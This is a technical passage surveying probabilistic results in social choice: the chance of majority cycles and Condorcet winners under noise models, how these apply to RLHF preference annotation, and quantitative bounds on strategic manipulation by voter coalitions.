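The theorem's condition is easy to check when Π is a finite list of distributions. For three alternatives, a linear program can find the mixture that maximizes the smallest of the three margins around a cycle. If this maximum is negative for both directions of the cycle, no mixture has a weak cycle. With more alternatives, it's enough to repeat this for every set of three, because a longer weak cycle always implies a weak cycle among three of its members. The linear program is unnecessary if every distribution in Π has strict majorities that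 follow the same ranking, because every mixture's majorities then follow that ranking too.

### Models that treat all alternatives alike

A model is neutral if renaming the alternatives in any permitted distribution gives another permitted distribution. Neutrality is a natural choice for a modeller who doesn't want to assume that some alternatives are more popular. However, every neutral model falls under the unfavourable case of Xia's theorem.

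Averaging any distribution in a neutral model with all its renamed versions gives each ranking probability 1/m!, which is the uniform distribution. For example, the six Mallows distributions centred on the rankings of three alternatives average to the uniform distribution if they have the same φ. The uniform distribution ties every pair of alternatives, so it has a weak cycle in every direction. Every neutral model therefore lets the adversary keep the chance of a cycle above some constant. This includes both example families in Xia's paper, Mallows and Plackett–Luce models with bounded parameters.

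Xia notes that some mixture of the distributions in a neutral model is uniform, but does so when discussing a different theorem. In the abstract, Xia concludes that the paradox and the impossibility theorem "may not be a big concern in practice". This impossibility theorem states that no rule can treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike and always pick a single winner.

The optimism is justified for that theorem because the profiles that cause trouble are exactly symmetric. With three alternatives, the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b must have equal counts, and so must the other three rankings. This gives four independent equations, so the chance of such a profile shrinks like 1/n² even in a neutral model. With four alternatives, the rate is 1/n⁶. These rates require a suitable tie-breaking method. Common methods, such as a fixed order of the alternatives, violate one of the conditions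 with a chance of order 1/√n under scoring rules such as Borda.

For cycles, the optimistic conclusion needs a model that isn't neutral, and choosing one requires knowing enough about the alternatives to exclude distributions that would support a cycle. Sometimes this is possible. If three answers to a factual question are correct, partly correct and wrong, it may be reasonable to assume that every annotator is more likely than not to order each pair correctly. But when the answers differ only in tone, there may be no reason to exclude any ranking as a centre. A defender of Xia's summary could plausibly reply that real populations are not chosen by an adversary and may rarely divide into three rotated camps, but that reassurance would come from evidence about the population rather than from the theorem.

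The theorem also does not specify how large a group must be before a cycle becomes likely. Suppose there are three equal camps with Plackett–Luce weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each camp assigns the weights to a different rotation of a, b and c. Each majority in the cycle then has an expected share of only 50.4%. By the normal approximation, the chance of a cycle is about 13% with 999 voters and reaches 99% at roughly 130,000, compared with about 2,700 for the Mallows camps. A cycle becomes nearly certain in both models as the number of voters grows, but its probability differs greatly between them at the size of a typical annotation team.

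### Failures that fill a region and failures on a boundary

We can represent each profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters holding each ranking. The inequalities for a cycle among three alternatives define one region of this space, and the reversed inequalities define another. Together, these regions take up 1/16 of the volume, which is the limiting chance of a cycle under impartial anonymous culture.

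Flanigan and colleagues give two general tests of whether noise removes a failure. If all profiles within a certain distance of some failing profile also fail, a small amount of noise leaves a large group inside the failing region, and the chance of failure approaches 1 exponentially as the group grows. If all the failing profiles lie on a finite number of flat pieces with no volume, such as the plane where a and b tie exactly, the chance of failure falls at least as fast as a constant divided by √n. The chance falls because a large noisy profile is approximately normally distributed, and a normal distribution that spreads in every direction gives zero probability to a set without volume.

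Cycles pass the first test. Suppose a third of the voters hold each of the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b. Two thirds of the voters then prefer a to b, so at least a sixth of all voters would have to change their rankings to produce a tie between a and b. The same is true of b against c and c against a. If the noise leaves each ranking unchanged with probability at least 11/12, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that at least a sixth of n voters change is at most e^(−n/72), which is about 0.1% for 501 voters. With Mallows noise, this cycle survives in a large enough group at every φ below 1, because the noise shrinks the expected majorities but does not reverse them.

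The picture also explains why a weak cycle is enough to keep the chance from falling to zero as n grows. The uniform distribution sits at a point where the two cyclic regions meet. Random variation moves the profile away from this point, and in 8.8% of cases it moves into a cyclic region. As n grows, the profile's shares move less, but the regions widen outwards from the point like cones, so the fraction of directions leading into them does not change.

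### The Condorcet criterion

The Condorcet criterion requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Positional scoring rules, such as plurality, Borda and veto, give points according to an alternative's place on each ballot, and they sometimes fail this criterion. Flanigan and colleagues prove that these failures fill regions for every such rule.

Borda can fail to elect the Condorcet winner in a group of 12 voters. Suppose five voters rank the alternatives a c b and seven rank them b a c. More than half of the voters put b first, so b is the Condorcet winner, but Borda gives 17 points to a and only 14 to b. If we copy this profile many times, the failure persists as long as fewer than one in sixteen voters change their ballots, so small amounts of noise will not remove it from a large group.

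Larger amounts of noise can make Borda elect the Condorcet winner. The five voters who prefer a to b rank a two places above b, while the other seven rank b only one place above a. Mallows noise reverses neighbours more often than alternatives that are further apart, so it reverses a larger share of the preferences for b. Once φ exceeds about 0.27, the expected majority between a and b reverses, and a, which Borda elects, becomes the Condorcet winner. This is consistent with the negative results of Flanigan and colleagues, who claim only that failures persist below some level of noise.

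With four or more alternatives, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can also guarantee participation, the property that no voter ever gets a better result by abstaining. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2023) gives a lower bound on the chance that a rule violates one of these criteria. A profile counts as a violation if the rule either fails to elect the Condorcet winner or lets a group of at most B voters gain by abstaining. The bound applies when the uniform distribution is a mixture of distributions in Π, as it is for all neutral models that are closed and strictly positive. For any rule and any B up to √n, the adversary can make the chance of a violation at least a constant times B/√n.

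The proof builds on an existing worst-case proof, which uses a short chain of profiles linked by adding or removing a few voters. Every rule must either reject a Condorcet winner or reward abstention somewhere along the chain. Xia scales up the chain and repeats it across the space of profiles, then counts the different violations that must result. He shows that the adversary can give these violations enough probability. The violations can be rare because they may all lie near boundaries where the winner changes. A group of B voters can move the profile by only about B votes, while random variation moves it by about √n.

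Copeland and maximin achieve the rate 1/√n for single voters, so no rule can beat them by more than a constant factor. For positional scoring rules and the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, the chance of a violation does not shrink as n grows. Xia proves the same lower bound for combining the Condorcet criterion with each of three other conditions: the rule is strategyproof, no voter gains by reversing her ballot, and the winner stays the same when voters raise it relative to the other alternatives.

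Whether 1/√n is small enough depends on the consequences of a violation. In one of Xia's examples, a violation leads to a new vote that costs one unit per voter. The expected cost is then proportional to n × 1/√n = √n, so it increases with the number of voters even though violations become rarer. The constant in the bound may also vary exponentially with m, so the theorem shows how fast violations can disappear but does not give a usable percentage for a particular vote.

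### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting fails Arrow's conditions only when there is a cycle. So if the adversary's mixtures have no weak cycles, the probability that majority voting meets the conditions approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This doesn't happen in any neutral model.

Flanigan and colleagues found another way around Arrow's theorem, which works even where cycles persist, for a reason they call trivial. In the version of the theorem they use, no rule for choosing a winner can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, elect any alternative that all voters rank first, and avoid having a dictator. Their rule elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one, where it elects a different alternative. Because of this exception, voter 1 does not count as a dictator under Arrow's definition.

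The exception almost never matters. With ten voters and three alternatives, there are 6¹⁰ profiles, about 60 million, and the rule departs from voter 1's wishes at only one of them. Independence can fail only at this profile or at others where every voter orders some pair the same way as in this one. If each voter's ranking contains some noise, the chance that all n voters match falls exponentially with n. So the rule satisfies the first two conditions with a probability close to 1 and the third by definition, even though voter 1 decides everything in practice.

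The trick works because Arrow's dictator must get her way at every profile, so a single exception is enough to avoid dictatorship. A smoothed version of independence, by contrast, holds despite rare exceptions. To treat the conditions more evenly, Flanigan and colleagues propose local non-dictatorship. It holds at a given profile if, with the other voters' rankings fixed, every voter could submit some ranking whose first choice would not win. The almost-dictatorship fails this test at nearly every profile, because voter 1 gets her first choice whatever she submits.

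No rule can meet the strengthened set of conditions in the worst case, since local non-dictatorship implies Arrow's original condition. In 2022, Flanigan and colleagues left open whether any rule can meet the set with high probability under noise. The familiar rules plurality, Borda, veto, maximin, Kemeny and Copeland do not do so when the noise is small, because they all violate independence on whole regions of profiles.

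## Chance of a cycle with many alternatives and few voters

Xia's theorem covers a fixed number of alternatives and a growing number of voters. But feedback on language models usually involves a handful of annotators and a vast set of possible responses to each prompt. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives RLHF and recommender systems as examples of this setting.

Even when a population's majorities follow one clear ranking, a few voters drawn from it will almost certainly produce a cycle if they rank enough alternatives of similar quality. Adding more voters from that population while keeping the alternatives fixed makes cycles vanish. Condorcet winners also tend to disappear as the number of alternatives grows, but more slowly, and one outstanding alternative can delay this for a long time.

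### How fast Condorcet winners disappear

Under impartial culture, with any fixed number of voters from three upwards, the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of alternatives grows. Garman and Kamien conjectured this in 1968 and Robert May proved it in 1971. May also found that with three voters the chance is close to 2.78/√m when m is large. For larger groups the rate remained unknown for about fifty years, until Sauermann found it for every odd n:

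P(Condorcet winner) ≈ C × m^(−(n−1)/(n+1))

Here C depends only on n. The exponent is 1/2 for three voters, 2/3 for five and 3/4 for seven, and it approaches 1 as n grows. So under impartial culture, adding voters makes a winner less likely.

A rough argument explains the exponent. Let k = (n + 1)/2 be the size of a bare majority. An alternative a is the Condorcet winner if no rival ranks above it on k or more ballots. Suppose a is in the top fraction x of every ballot. The chance that a given rival ranks above a on k particular ballots is then at most x^k. There are m − 1 rivals, so a has a reasonable chance of beating them all once x^k is about 1/m, or x is about m^(−1/k). With three voters and 10,000 alternatives, for example, a has to be in roughly the top 1% on all three ballots. Random rankings put a that high on all n ballots with probability x^n, or m^(−n/k). Any of the m alternatives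 could be the winner, so we multiply by m to get m^(1−n/k), which is Sauermann's rate.

Her proof makes this exact by letting each voter give each alternative an independent random number between 0 and 1 and rank the alternatives by these numbers. Once the numbers for an alternative a are fixed, its contests with different rivals are independent, so the chance that a beats all m − 1 rivals is the chance that it beats one of them, raised to the power m − 1. For three voters, approximating the resulting integral to one more term gives the chance of a winner as about 2.78/√m − 2/m, which is within one percentage point of the exact figures for three to eight alternatives. The formula gives about 44% for 30 alternatives and 26% for 100.

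A Condorcet winner can again be less likely than under impartial culture. If three voters' rankings are drawn at random from the rotations of one ranking of m alternatives, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to about 3/m, or about 3% for 100 alternatives.

Lin and colleagues prove that under impartial culture, for any fixed number of voters, the chance that some alternative has at least two supporters against every rival tends to zero as the number of alternatives grows. With 101 voters, a Condorcet winner needs at least 51 supporters against each rival, so the chance that one exists also tends to zero. Some alternative always has at least one supporter against every rival, because any voter's favourite has that voter's support.

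The proof resembles the argument above, with n − 1 in place of k, because a has at least two supporters against every rival only if no rival ranks above it on n − 1 or more ballots. This gives a rate of m^(−1/(n−1)), apart from logarithmic factors. For three voters this is May's rate. For 101 voters the exponent is only −1/100, so a thousand times as many alternatives would lower the chance by about 7%, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The lemma is therefore informative for three or five annotators, but with a hundred, no real set of responses is large enough to come near the limit it describes.

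Both numbers can also grow together. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, shows that under impartial culture, when n is much larger than m⁴, the chance of a winner is at most of the order of

(√(ln m) × ln ln m)/m + m²/√n

which tends to zero. The condition is demanding, since 100 alternatives would require far more than 100 million voters, and Pittel leaves open whether it can be relaxed. The version of August 2025 corrects an error in the original manuscript. Lin and colleagues cite a much stronger bound, with m^(−ℓ) for every ℓ > 0 in place of the first term. That cannot be right, because with unlimited voters the chance itself is of order 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors. In that limit it is 51% for 10 alternatives and about 16% for 50.

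### Why some cycle becomes almost certain

With an odd number of voters, a missing Condorcet winner implies a cycle, so the results above make cycles likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as the number of responses grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 much faster than the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches 0. Under impartial culture with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere among m responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂m), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of annotators. The paper swaps this notation, writing n for the number of responses and m for the number of annotators, so its theorem could be misread as saying that cycles become certain as the number of annotators grows.

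The core of the proof takes a few lines. Split the responses into groups of three so that no response is in two groups, and leave out any that remain. The order in which an annotator ranks one group is independent of the order in which she ranks another. With three annotators, each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, the 5.6% calculated earlier. A profile without cycles has to avoid one in every group, so

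P(no cycle) ≤ (17/18)^⌊m/3⌋

where ⌊m/3⌋ is the number of complete groups. The table compares this bound with the chance of a Condorcet winner.

| Responses, ranked by three annotators | Chance of a cycle | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 30 | at least 43% | about 44% |
| 100 | at least 84% | about 26% |
| 300 | at least 99.6% | about 15% |

Thirty responses contain 4,060 triples, of which about 226 are cyclic on average. The 43% lower bound is conservative because it uses only ten of these triples. Larger groups give a higher bound. Three annotators have a 20.2% chance of producing no Condorcet winner among six responses, so dividing the 30 responses into five groups of six raises the bound to 67%.

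Adding annotators doesn't make cycles less likely under impartial culture. With many annotators, each triple is cyclic with probability 8.8%, and the lower bound on the chance of a cycle among 30 responses rises to 60%.

The proof has to treat the case of four annotators separately. A strict majority of four is three, so a cycle among three responses would need nine pairwise preferences that agree with it, and four annotators can supply at most eight. The smallest possible cycle has four responses, and it arises only when each annotator holds a different rotation of the same ranking. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the responses into groups of four, each of which forms such a cycle with probability 1/2,304. The chance of a cycle still tends to one as the number of responses grows, but the lower bound for 300 responses is only 3%. The true chance is higher, because the argument ignores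 every cycle that includes responses from more than one group. Ties are a separate reason to prefer an odd number of annotators, since a tied pair has no majority.

### Differences in quality

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Plackett–Luce model (which they call the Luce model), where some responses can be better than others. They assume every weight lies between two positive bounds, A and B, and the constants in the theorem now depend on A, B and the number of annotators.

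For three annotators and three responses with weights u, v and w, the chance of a cycle is

12(uvw)² / ((u + v + w)³ (u + v)(v + w)(w + u))

With equal weights, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 it is still 2.5%, even though an annotator has an 80% chance of preferring the best response to the worst. With weights of 100, 10 and 1 it falls to about 0.007%. Clear differences in quality therefore make cycles less likely within a single triple.

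They do much less to suppress cycles in a large set. The triples argument still applies, because disjoint triples remain independent in Plackett–Luce rankings. Each annotator draws an independent random waiting time for each response, which tends to be shorter when the response's weight is larger, and ranks the responses from the shortest time to the longest.

The published proof gives a very conservative lower bound of (A²/(6B²))^n on the chance of a cycle in each triple. For three annotators and weights between A = 1 and B = 4, this is about one in a million, so the bound guarantees an even chance of a cycle only when there are about 1.8 million responses.

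Choosing the triples more carefully gives a much better figure. If we sort 300 responses by weight and cut the list into 100 consecutive triples, the weights can differ by more than 10% within at most 14 triples, because 15 such differences would multiply to more than the allowed factor of 4. In each of the other 86 triples, the responses are nearly equal, and the formula gives at least a 5.5% chance of a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore above 99%, almost the same as under impartial culture. The range of quality hardly matters, because a large set of responses within a bounded range must contain many that are nearly equal.

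More annotators can separate responses of nearly equal weight, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of responses. Suppose the weights run from 1 to 4, each larger than the last by the same ratio. Keeping the typical sampling error in a majority no larger than a response's expected lead over its neighbour then takes about 1,750 annotators for 30 responses and about 186,000 for 300. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier result that cycles disappear under a single Plackett–Luce model as the group grows, because that result assumes a fixed list of responses with different weights, and a longer list needs a larger group.

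Liu and colleagues prove that, with bounded weights, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls at Sauermann's rate for odd n, apart from logarithmic factors. For even n it falls at a rate of 1/m, because a rival can then block a winner by tying with it. The result still holds if a few annotators (for example, one of five) rank the responses arbitrarily, as long as the others draw their rankings independently of them.

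Liu and colleagues find it surprising that the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows, even when one response has a much larger weight than the rest. This happens because each added response is another rival that might beat the strong one. Suppose one response has weight 100 and all the others have weight 1, so that an annotator prefers it to any given rival with a probability of 99%. The probability that at least two of three annotators prefer a given rival is then about 0.03%. The strong response is the Condorcet winner with a probability of at least 97% against 99 rivals and at least 70% against 999. With 10,000 rivals, about three beat it on average.

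Here extra annotators do help. With five annotators, a given rival has about a one in 100,000 chance of beating the strong response, so on average it takes roughly 100,000 rivals before one does. A response that is clearly better than the rest can therefore remain the winner in any set a developer is likely to collect, even though the theorem is correct about the limit. Sauermann makes a similar point about her friends choosing a holiday rental. Some rentals are better than others, so it isn't surprising that groups of friends usually agree on one.

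If the weights have no upper bound, a Condorcet winner can remain likely even as the chance of a cycle approaches 100% with a growing number of responses. Suppose each response has twice the weight of the next one down. Any three consecutive responses then have weights in the ratio 4:2:1, and with three annotators they form a cycle with probability 2.5%. The chance of a cycle somewhere in the list is at least 22% for 30 responses and 91% for 300. Yet the best response loses to the second-best with a probability of only 26%, to the third-best with a probability of 10%, and to those further down with rapidly shrinking probabilities. These probabilities add up to about 41%, so the best response is the Condorcet winner with a probability of at least 58%, however long the list is. No real set of 300 responses spans such a range of quality, but the example shows why the risk of a cycle and the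 risk of having no Condorcet winner need separate figures.

### When a cycle among poor responses matters

Like the committee hiring one person, a developer who wants a single best response can ignore any cycle below a Condorcet winner. The table's column for Condorcet winners is therefore the relevant one, and the near-certainty of a cycle with 300 responses doesn't matter here.

Cycles among lower-ranked responses matter when the order of those responses has consequences. RLHF rewards a language model for the responses it produces during training, and many of these may be mediocre early on. Their relative scores influence how the model changes, even where majority preferences cycle and so give no consistent order. A developer who uses rankings to discard the worst half of a dataset has a similar problem, because if a cycle spans the cut-off, no majority ranking justifies which responses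 are kept. The harm depends on how much the responses in the cycle differ. A cycle among nearly equal responses may cause only small losses however they are scored, while a cycle among responses that differ in safety or political slant could be serious.

It also matters whose preferences the annotators represent. Under Plackett–Luce with different weights, the population's majorities do not cycle, so the cycles in the theorem appear only in the rankings of the few sampled annotators. Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. This is sound if the annotators are the people whose preferences count, as on a panel with authority to decide. But if three annotators represent a million users, a cycle among their rankings may be only sampling error, and a reward model that removes it may represent the users better than the three annotators'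 majorities do. The theorem alone does not show which case applies, because a cycle in a small sample looks the same whether or not the population has one.

Like impartial culture, Plackett–Luce ignores any similarity between responses other than in quality. When preferences have more structure, the chance of a Condorcet winner can fall much more slowly as alternatives are added. Spatial models, which are common in political science, assume that voters prefer alternatives close to their own position. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports a result by Brandt and Seedig for 15 voters under one such model, where the chance of a Condorcet winner was 98% with three alternatives and still 59% with 50. Under impartial culture, the chances approach 91% and about 16% as the number of voters grows. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other distributions of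 preferences.

Here m should be the number of responses being compared in the decision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses and that developers usually stop fine-tuning before it converges. If three annotators rank four responses and the developer keeps the best one, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 11% under impartial culture, and the limits for large m are irrelevant. Those limits become relevant when a system searches hundreds or thousands of candidate responses for the one people would like best. The annotators have never compared most of those candidates, so we cannot tell from their votes whether a Condorcet winner exists among them.

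## Chance that a coalition can change the winner

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile for almost every voting rule, but it doesn't tell us how many there are. For small groups we can count them. Suppose three voters use plurality to choose among a, b and c, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If they have three different favourites, a wins the tie. A voter with the ranking b c a prefers c to a, so she can gain by voting for c, which then wins with two votes. A voter with the ranking c b a can likewise gain by voting for b. At least one of these opportunities exists in 36 of the 216 profiles, and no single voter can manipulate any of the others. Under impartial culture, the chance that some voter can manipulate is therefore 16.7%, three times the chance of a majority cycle.

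### Rules that are far from a dictatorship

Another rule might have fewer manipulable profiles. The almost-dictatorship described earlier, which elects voter 1's favourite at every profile but one, has very few, but only because it is nearly a dictatorship. The question is whether manipulation can be rare under a rule that isn't close to any of the theorem's exceptions.

We measure how close two rules are by their distance, the fraction of all profiles at which they pick different winners. A rule is ε-far from a dictatorship if its distance from every dictatorship is at least ε. The three-voter plurality rule above is at distance 80/216, or 37%, from the nearest dictatorship. Distance from rules with only two possible winners also matters, because a majority vote between two fixed alternatives is strategyproof. For the plurality rule, this distance is 56/216, or 26%, because b and c each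 win at 56 profiles, and removing either as a possible winner means changing the result at those 56 profiles.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when a randomly chosen voter replaces her ballot with a random ranking, in a profile drawn under impartial culture. If the rule is at least ε-far from both kinds of exception, the chance that she prefers the new winner to the original one is at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a positive constant. For neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n. Friedgut and colleagues describe their value of C as extremely low, so the first bound is informative only about how the chance scales with n.

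Friedgut and colleagues' proof uses majority cycles. If random manipulations rarely succeed, then whether the rule elects a or b can depend only slightly on where voters rank c. They use such a rule to build a pairwise comparison method that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and seldom produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem implies that such a method is close to a dictatorship or nearly always ranks the same alternative first or last. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

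For four or more alternatives, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that a neutral rule at distance ε from every rule that depends on only one voter is manipulable at a fraction of at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰)

of all profiles. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality assumption and covered every m from three upwards, at the price of a much smaller bound:

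ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶)

Here ε is the distance from the set of strategyproof rules. The neutrality assumption is worth dropping because no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike can always pick a single winner. Most common rules break ties in a way that favours some alternative, so they aren't neutral. Mossel and Rácz also mention search engines that combine several rankings of web pages and exclude some pages in a child-safe mode.

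With 100 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 9 × 10⁻³¹ and the second about 10⁻²⁸⁸. Under plurality, the true chance that one voter can manipulate is about 20%, so the bounds are far too small to use as estimates. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise theirs.

The bounds still mattered because they shrink only polynomially in n and m. If each added voter halved the share of manipulable profiles, it would eventually fall below the bound. So a rule that stays a fixed distance from the exceptions cannot make manipulation exponentially rare.

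These results also weakened a popular defence of voting rules. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed choosing rules under which a beneficial lie is hard to compute. With 20 alternatives, a voter has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots, far too many to test. But the proof by Isaksson and colleagues finds manipulations that rearrange only four neighbouring alternatives, and a voter with 20 alternatives has at most 408 of those to try. If profiles are uniformly random, a computer that tries random changes of this kind for random voters will succeed after a number of attempts that is, on average, polynomial in the numbers of voters and alternatives.

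Friedgut and colleagues think computational hardness may still offer some protection against manipulation, because real votes are not uniformly random. Also, even if some voter can easily find a lie that helps them, most voters may be unable to find one or may have none to find.

### The B/√n law

General bounds have to cover every conceivable rule, so they give little information about the rules people use. Earlier results had placed the chance that a single voter can manipulate Borda under impartial culture between the orders of 1/n⁶⁷ and 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, and ignoring constants, that range runs from 10⁻²⁶⁸ to 1%.

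Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, showed that the upper end is right, and extended the result to coalitions. Let B be the largest coalition allowed. The event is that some group of at most B voters exists whose members can change their ballots together and get a winner that they all prefer. For large n and a fixed number of alternatives, its probability under impartial culture is of order

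min(B/√n, 1)

meaning that it lies between two constant multiples of this quantity. The result covers plurality, Borda, veto and every other scoring rule with whole-number points, as well as Copeland, maximin, the single transferable vote, and two rules that resolve cycles by comparing the sizes of majorities (ranked pairs and Schulze). It also holds in the smoothed model, for the most harmful choice of distributions, if the permitted set is closed and strictly positive and has the uniform distribution as one of its mixtures. Every neutral set has such a mixture.

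The √n comes from the size of a typical lead when no alternative is favoured in advance. Under plurality with three alternatives, each voter adds 1 to a's lead over b with probability 1/3, subtracts 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The lead therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation √(2n/3), which is about 82 votes for n = 10,000. Suppose a wins and b comes second. Voters with the ranking c b a can help b by switching their votes from c to b, and each switch reduces a's lead by one. Roughly 1,700 of the 10,000 voters hold that ranking, which is more than enough to overturn a typical lead. A coalition of B such voters succeeds if a's lead is smaller than B, or equal to B with a tie-break that favours b. Leads spread over a range of about √n votes, so the chance that the lead falls within B votes of zero is proportional to B/√n when B is small.

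The normal approximation gives the constants for this example.

| Coalition size B, with 10,000 voters | B/√n | Chance that some coalition of this size can manipulate plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 1 | 89% |
| 200 | 2 | 99.8% |

In an electorate of 10,000, a coalition of about 100 voters, or 1%, has an 89% chance of being able to change the winner. In an electorate of a million, a coalition needs about 1,000 voters, or 0.1%, for the same chance. As the electorate grows, a coalition needs more members but a smaller share of the vote. For other rules and other values of m, the theorem gives the same growth rate but not the constants, so the number needed could be a few times larger or smaller than √n.

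These figures assume that the voters who could change the winner find each other. In a group of 100 voters chosen before anyone knows the result, only about 17 will rank the third-placed alternative first and the runner-up second, so a group would need about 600 members to include 100 such voters. The manipulators also need to know which two alternatives lead and by how much, but the theorem doesn't account for this requirement. The probability of an opportunity is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a successful manipulation, which may be much lower in a large secret ballot.

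The law also applies to the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whatever their motives. The number of honest mistakes needed to change the winner can therefore be on the same scale as the number of lies. Under impartial culture, there is a substantial chance that a few dozen misread ballots among 10,000 would be enough to change the result.

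### A gradual transition

Earlier work had shown that in a large election with n voters, coalitions much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner, while coalitions much larger than √n almost always can. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) studies the coalitions in between, those of size c√n for a constant c.

Even a coalition named in advance can elect any alternative it likes with a probability as close to 1 as we want, if c is large enough and several conditions hold. The number of alternatives must be fixed, the rule must treat all voters alike, and voters must draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which gives every ranking a positive probability. Each alternative must also keep some minimum chance of winning as n grows, which rules out populations with a clear favourite.

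The formula for a sufficient c gives a larger value than necessary. For three alternatives under impartial culture and a 90% chance of success, it gives c ≈ 386. With 10,000 voters, that would be a coalition of 38,600, which is larger than the electorate. The guarantee is therefore informative only for electorates above about 150,000.

The result for small c needs a further assumption, so Mossel and colleagues consider only generalized scoring rules. Under these rules, a fixed, finite set of flat boundaries divides the space of profiles into regions, and the winner is the same throughout each region. One such boundary is the set of profiles at which two Borda scores are equal. All six voting rules in the table near the beginning are generalized scoring rules. The assumption excludes, for example, a rule that numbers the alternatives from 1 to m, adds up the numbers of all the voters' favourites,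 and picks the winner by the remainder after division by m. That rule treats voters alike, but any single voter can always elect any alternative.

For generalized scoring rules, the limiting probability that a coalition of size c√n can change the winner is at most a constant times c, so it approaches 0 as c does. For every positive c, it lies strictly between 0 and 1. It also varies smoothly with c, so there is no threshold at which coalitions suddenly become effective. The plurality figures above fit this pattern, rising from 14% at c = 0.1 to 60% at c = 0.5 and 89% at c = 1.

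In many search problems, the hardest cases cluster at an abrupt transition, while problems with gradual transitions tend to be easy. Mossel and colleagues therefore take the smooth curve to suggest that deciding whether a given coalition can manipulate is usually easy in practice. This inference from other problems is not a proof, but experiments by Toby Walsh on veto and the single transferable vote had already indicated the same. The smooth curve also suggests that the margin of victory is usually easy to compute, which would help election auditors.

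### When one alternative has a clear lead

The B/√n law applies to populations close to a tie. Suppose instead that each of 10,000 voters independently votes for a with probability 40%, for b with probability 35% and for c with probability 25%. The expected lead of a over b is 500 votes, with a standard deviation of about 86. A coalition of 100 succeeds only if the lead is at least 400 votes below its expected value, which has a probability of about two in a million. If half of c's supporters rank b second, a coalition of 500 would succeed about half the time.

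Xia proves more generally that if no mixture of the permitted distributions produces a tie between a winner and the alternative the coalition wants to elect, then coalitions of order √n succeed only with exponentially small probability. In such populations, a coalition needs a fixed share of the voters to have a realistic chance. The condition resembles the one for cycles, with a tie for first place in place of a weak majority cycle.

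For any generalized scoring rule and any closed, strictly positive set of distributions, the chance of manipulation is also at most a constant times B/√n, whatever the adversary does. A modeller who knows nothing about which alternatives are popular can therefore treat this rate as the worst case, and good evidence of a clear favourite can justify a far lower estimate.

### When an adversary can alter some votes

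Xia relaxes the smoothed model's assumption of independent noise by adding a second adversary, who sees the voters' randomly drawn rankings and can change up to a fixed share ψ of them. The changes can follow any pattern, so the model covers cases such as a faulty form that scrambles 1% of the ballots or a small group of participants who copy one another.

The second adversary represents the worst that could go wrong with the data. It is separate from the manipulating coalition, which acts afterwards on the altered profile.

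Under the same conditions as the B/√n law, for every ψ above zero, the chance that a coalition can manipulate the result no longer vanishes as n grows, even if the coalition has only one member, because ψn eventually exceeds any multiple of √n. In the plurality example with 10,000 voters and no favourite, an adversary who may alter 1% of the votes can move 100 votes from the leader to the runner-up, closing a lead of up to 200. In about 99.8% of profiles, this brings the two close enough for one voter to change the winner. With a million voters, the adversary can close a lead of up to 20,000, while the standard deviation of the lead is only about 800.

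A wide enough lead still protects the result. When a has 40% and b has 35%, altering 1% of the votes reduces the expected lead from five percentage points to three, and the chance of manipulation by a small coalition remains exponentially small. Altering 2.5% removes the lead altogether. This suggests that anyone collecting votes or annotations can check a result by comparing the observed lead with twice the share of entries that could plausibly be corrupt. The factor of two is specific to plurality, because under Borda one altered ballot can change the difference between two scores by as much as 2(m − 1) points.

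### Making the last-placed alternative win

Some manipulations are more harmful than others. Replacing a winner with a close runner-up may cost the group little, but electing the alternative with the lowest score looks much worse. Xia calculates how often a coalition can do this under scoring rules with whole-number points, and finds a probability of order

min(B/√n, 1)^(m−1)

for large n and for B above some constant, under the same conditions on the permitted distributions.

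The exponent reflects how many near-ties the coalition needs. B voters can lift the last alternative above all the others only if all the scores lie within about B points of each other. This requires m − 1 independent differences to be small at once, and each is small with a probability of about B/√n. With 10,000 voters, five alternatives and a coalition of ten, the chance of electing the last alternative is of order 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, while the chance of electing some alternative that the coalition prefers is of order one in ten. Doubling the coalition multiplies the chance of electing the last alternative by 16 but only doubles the chance of electing some preferred alternative.

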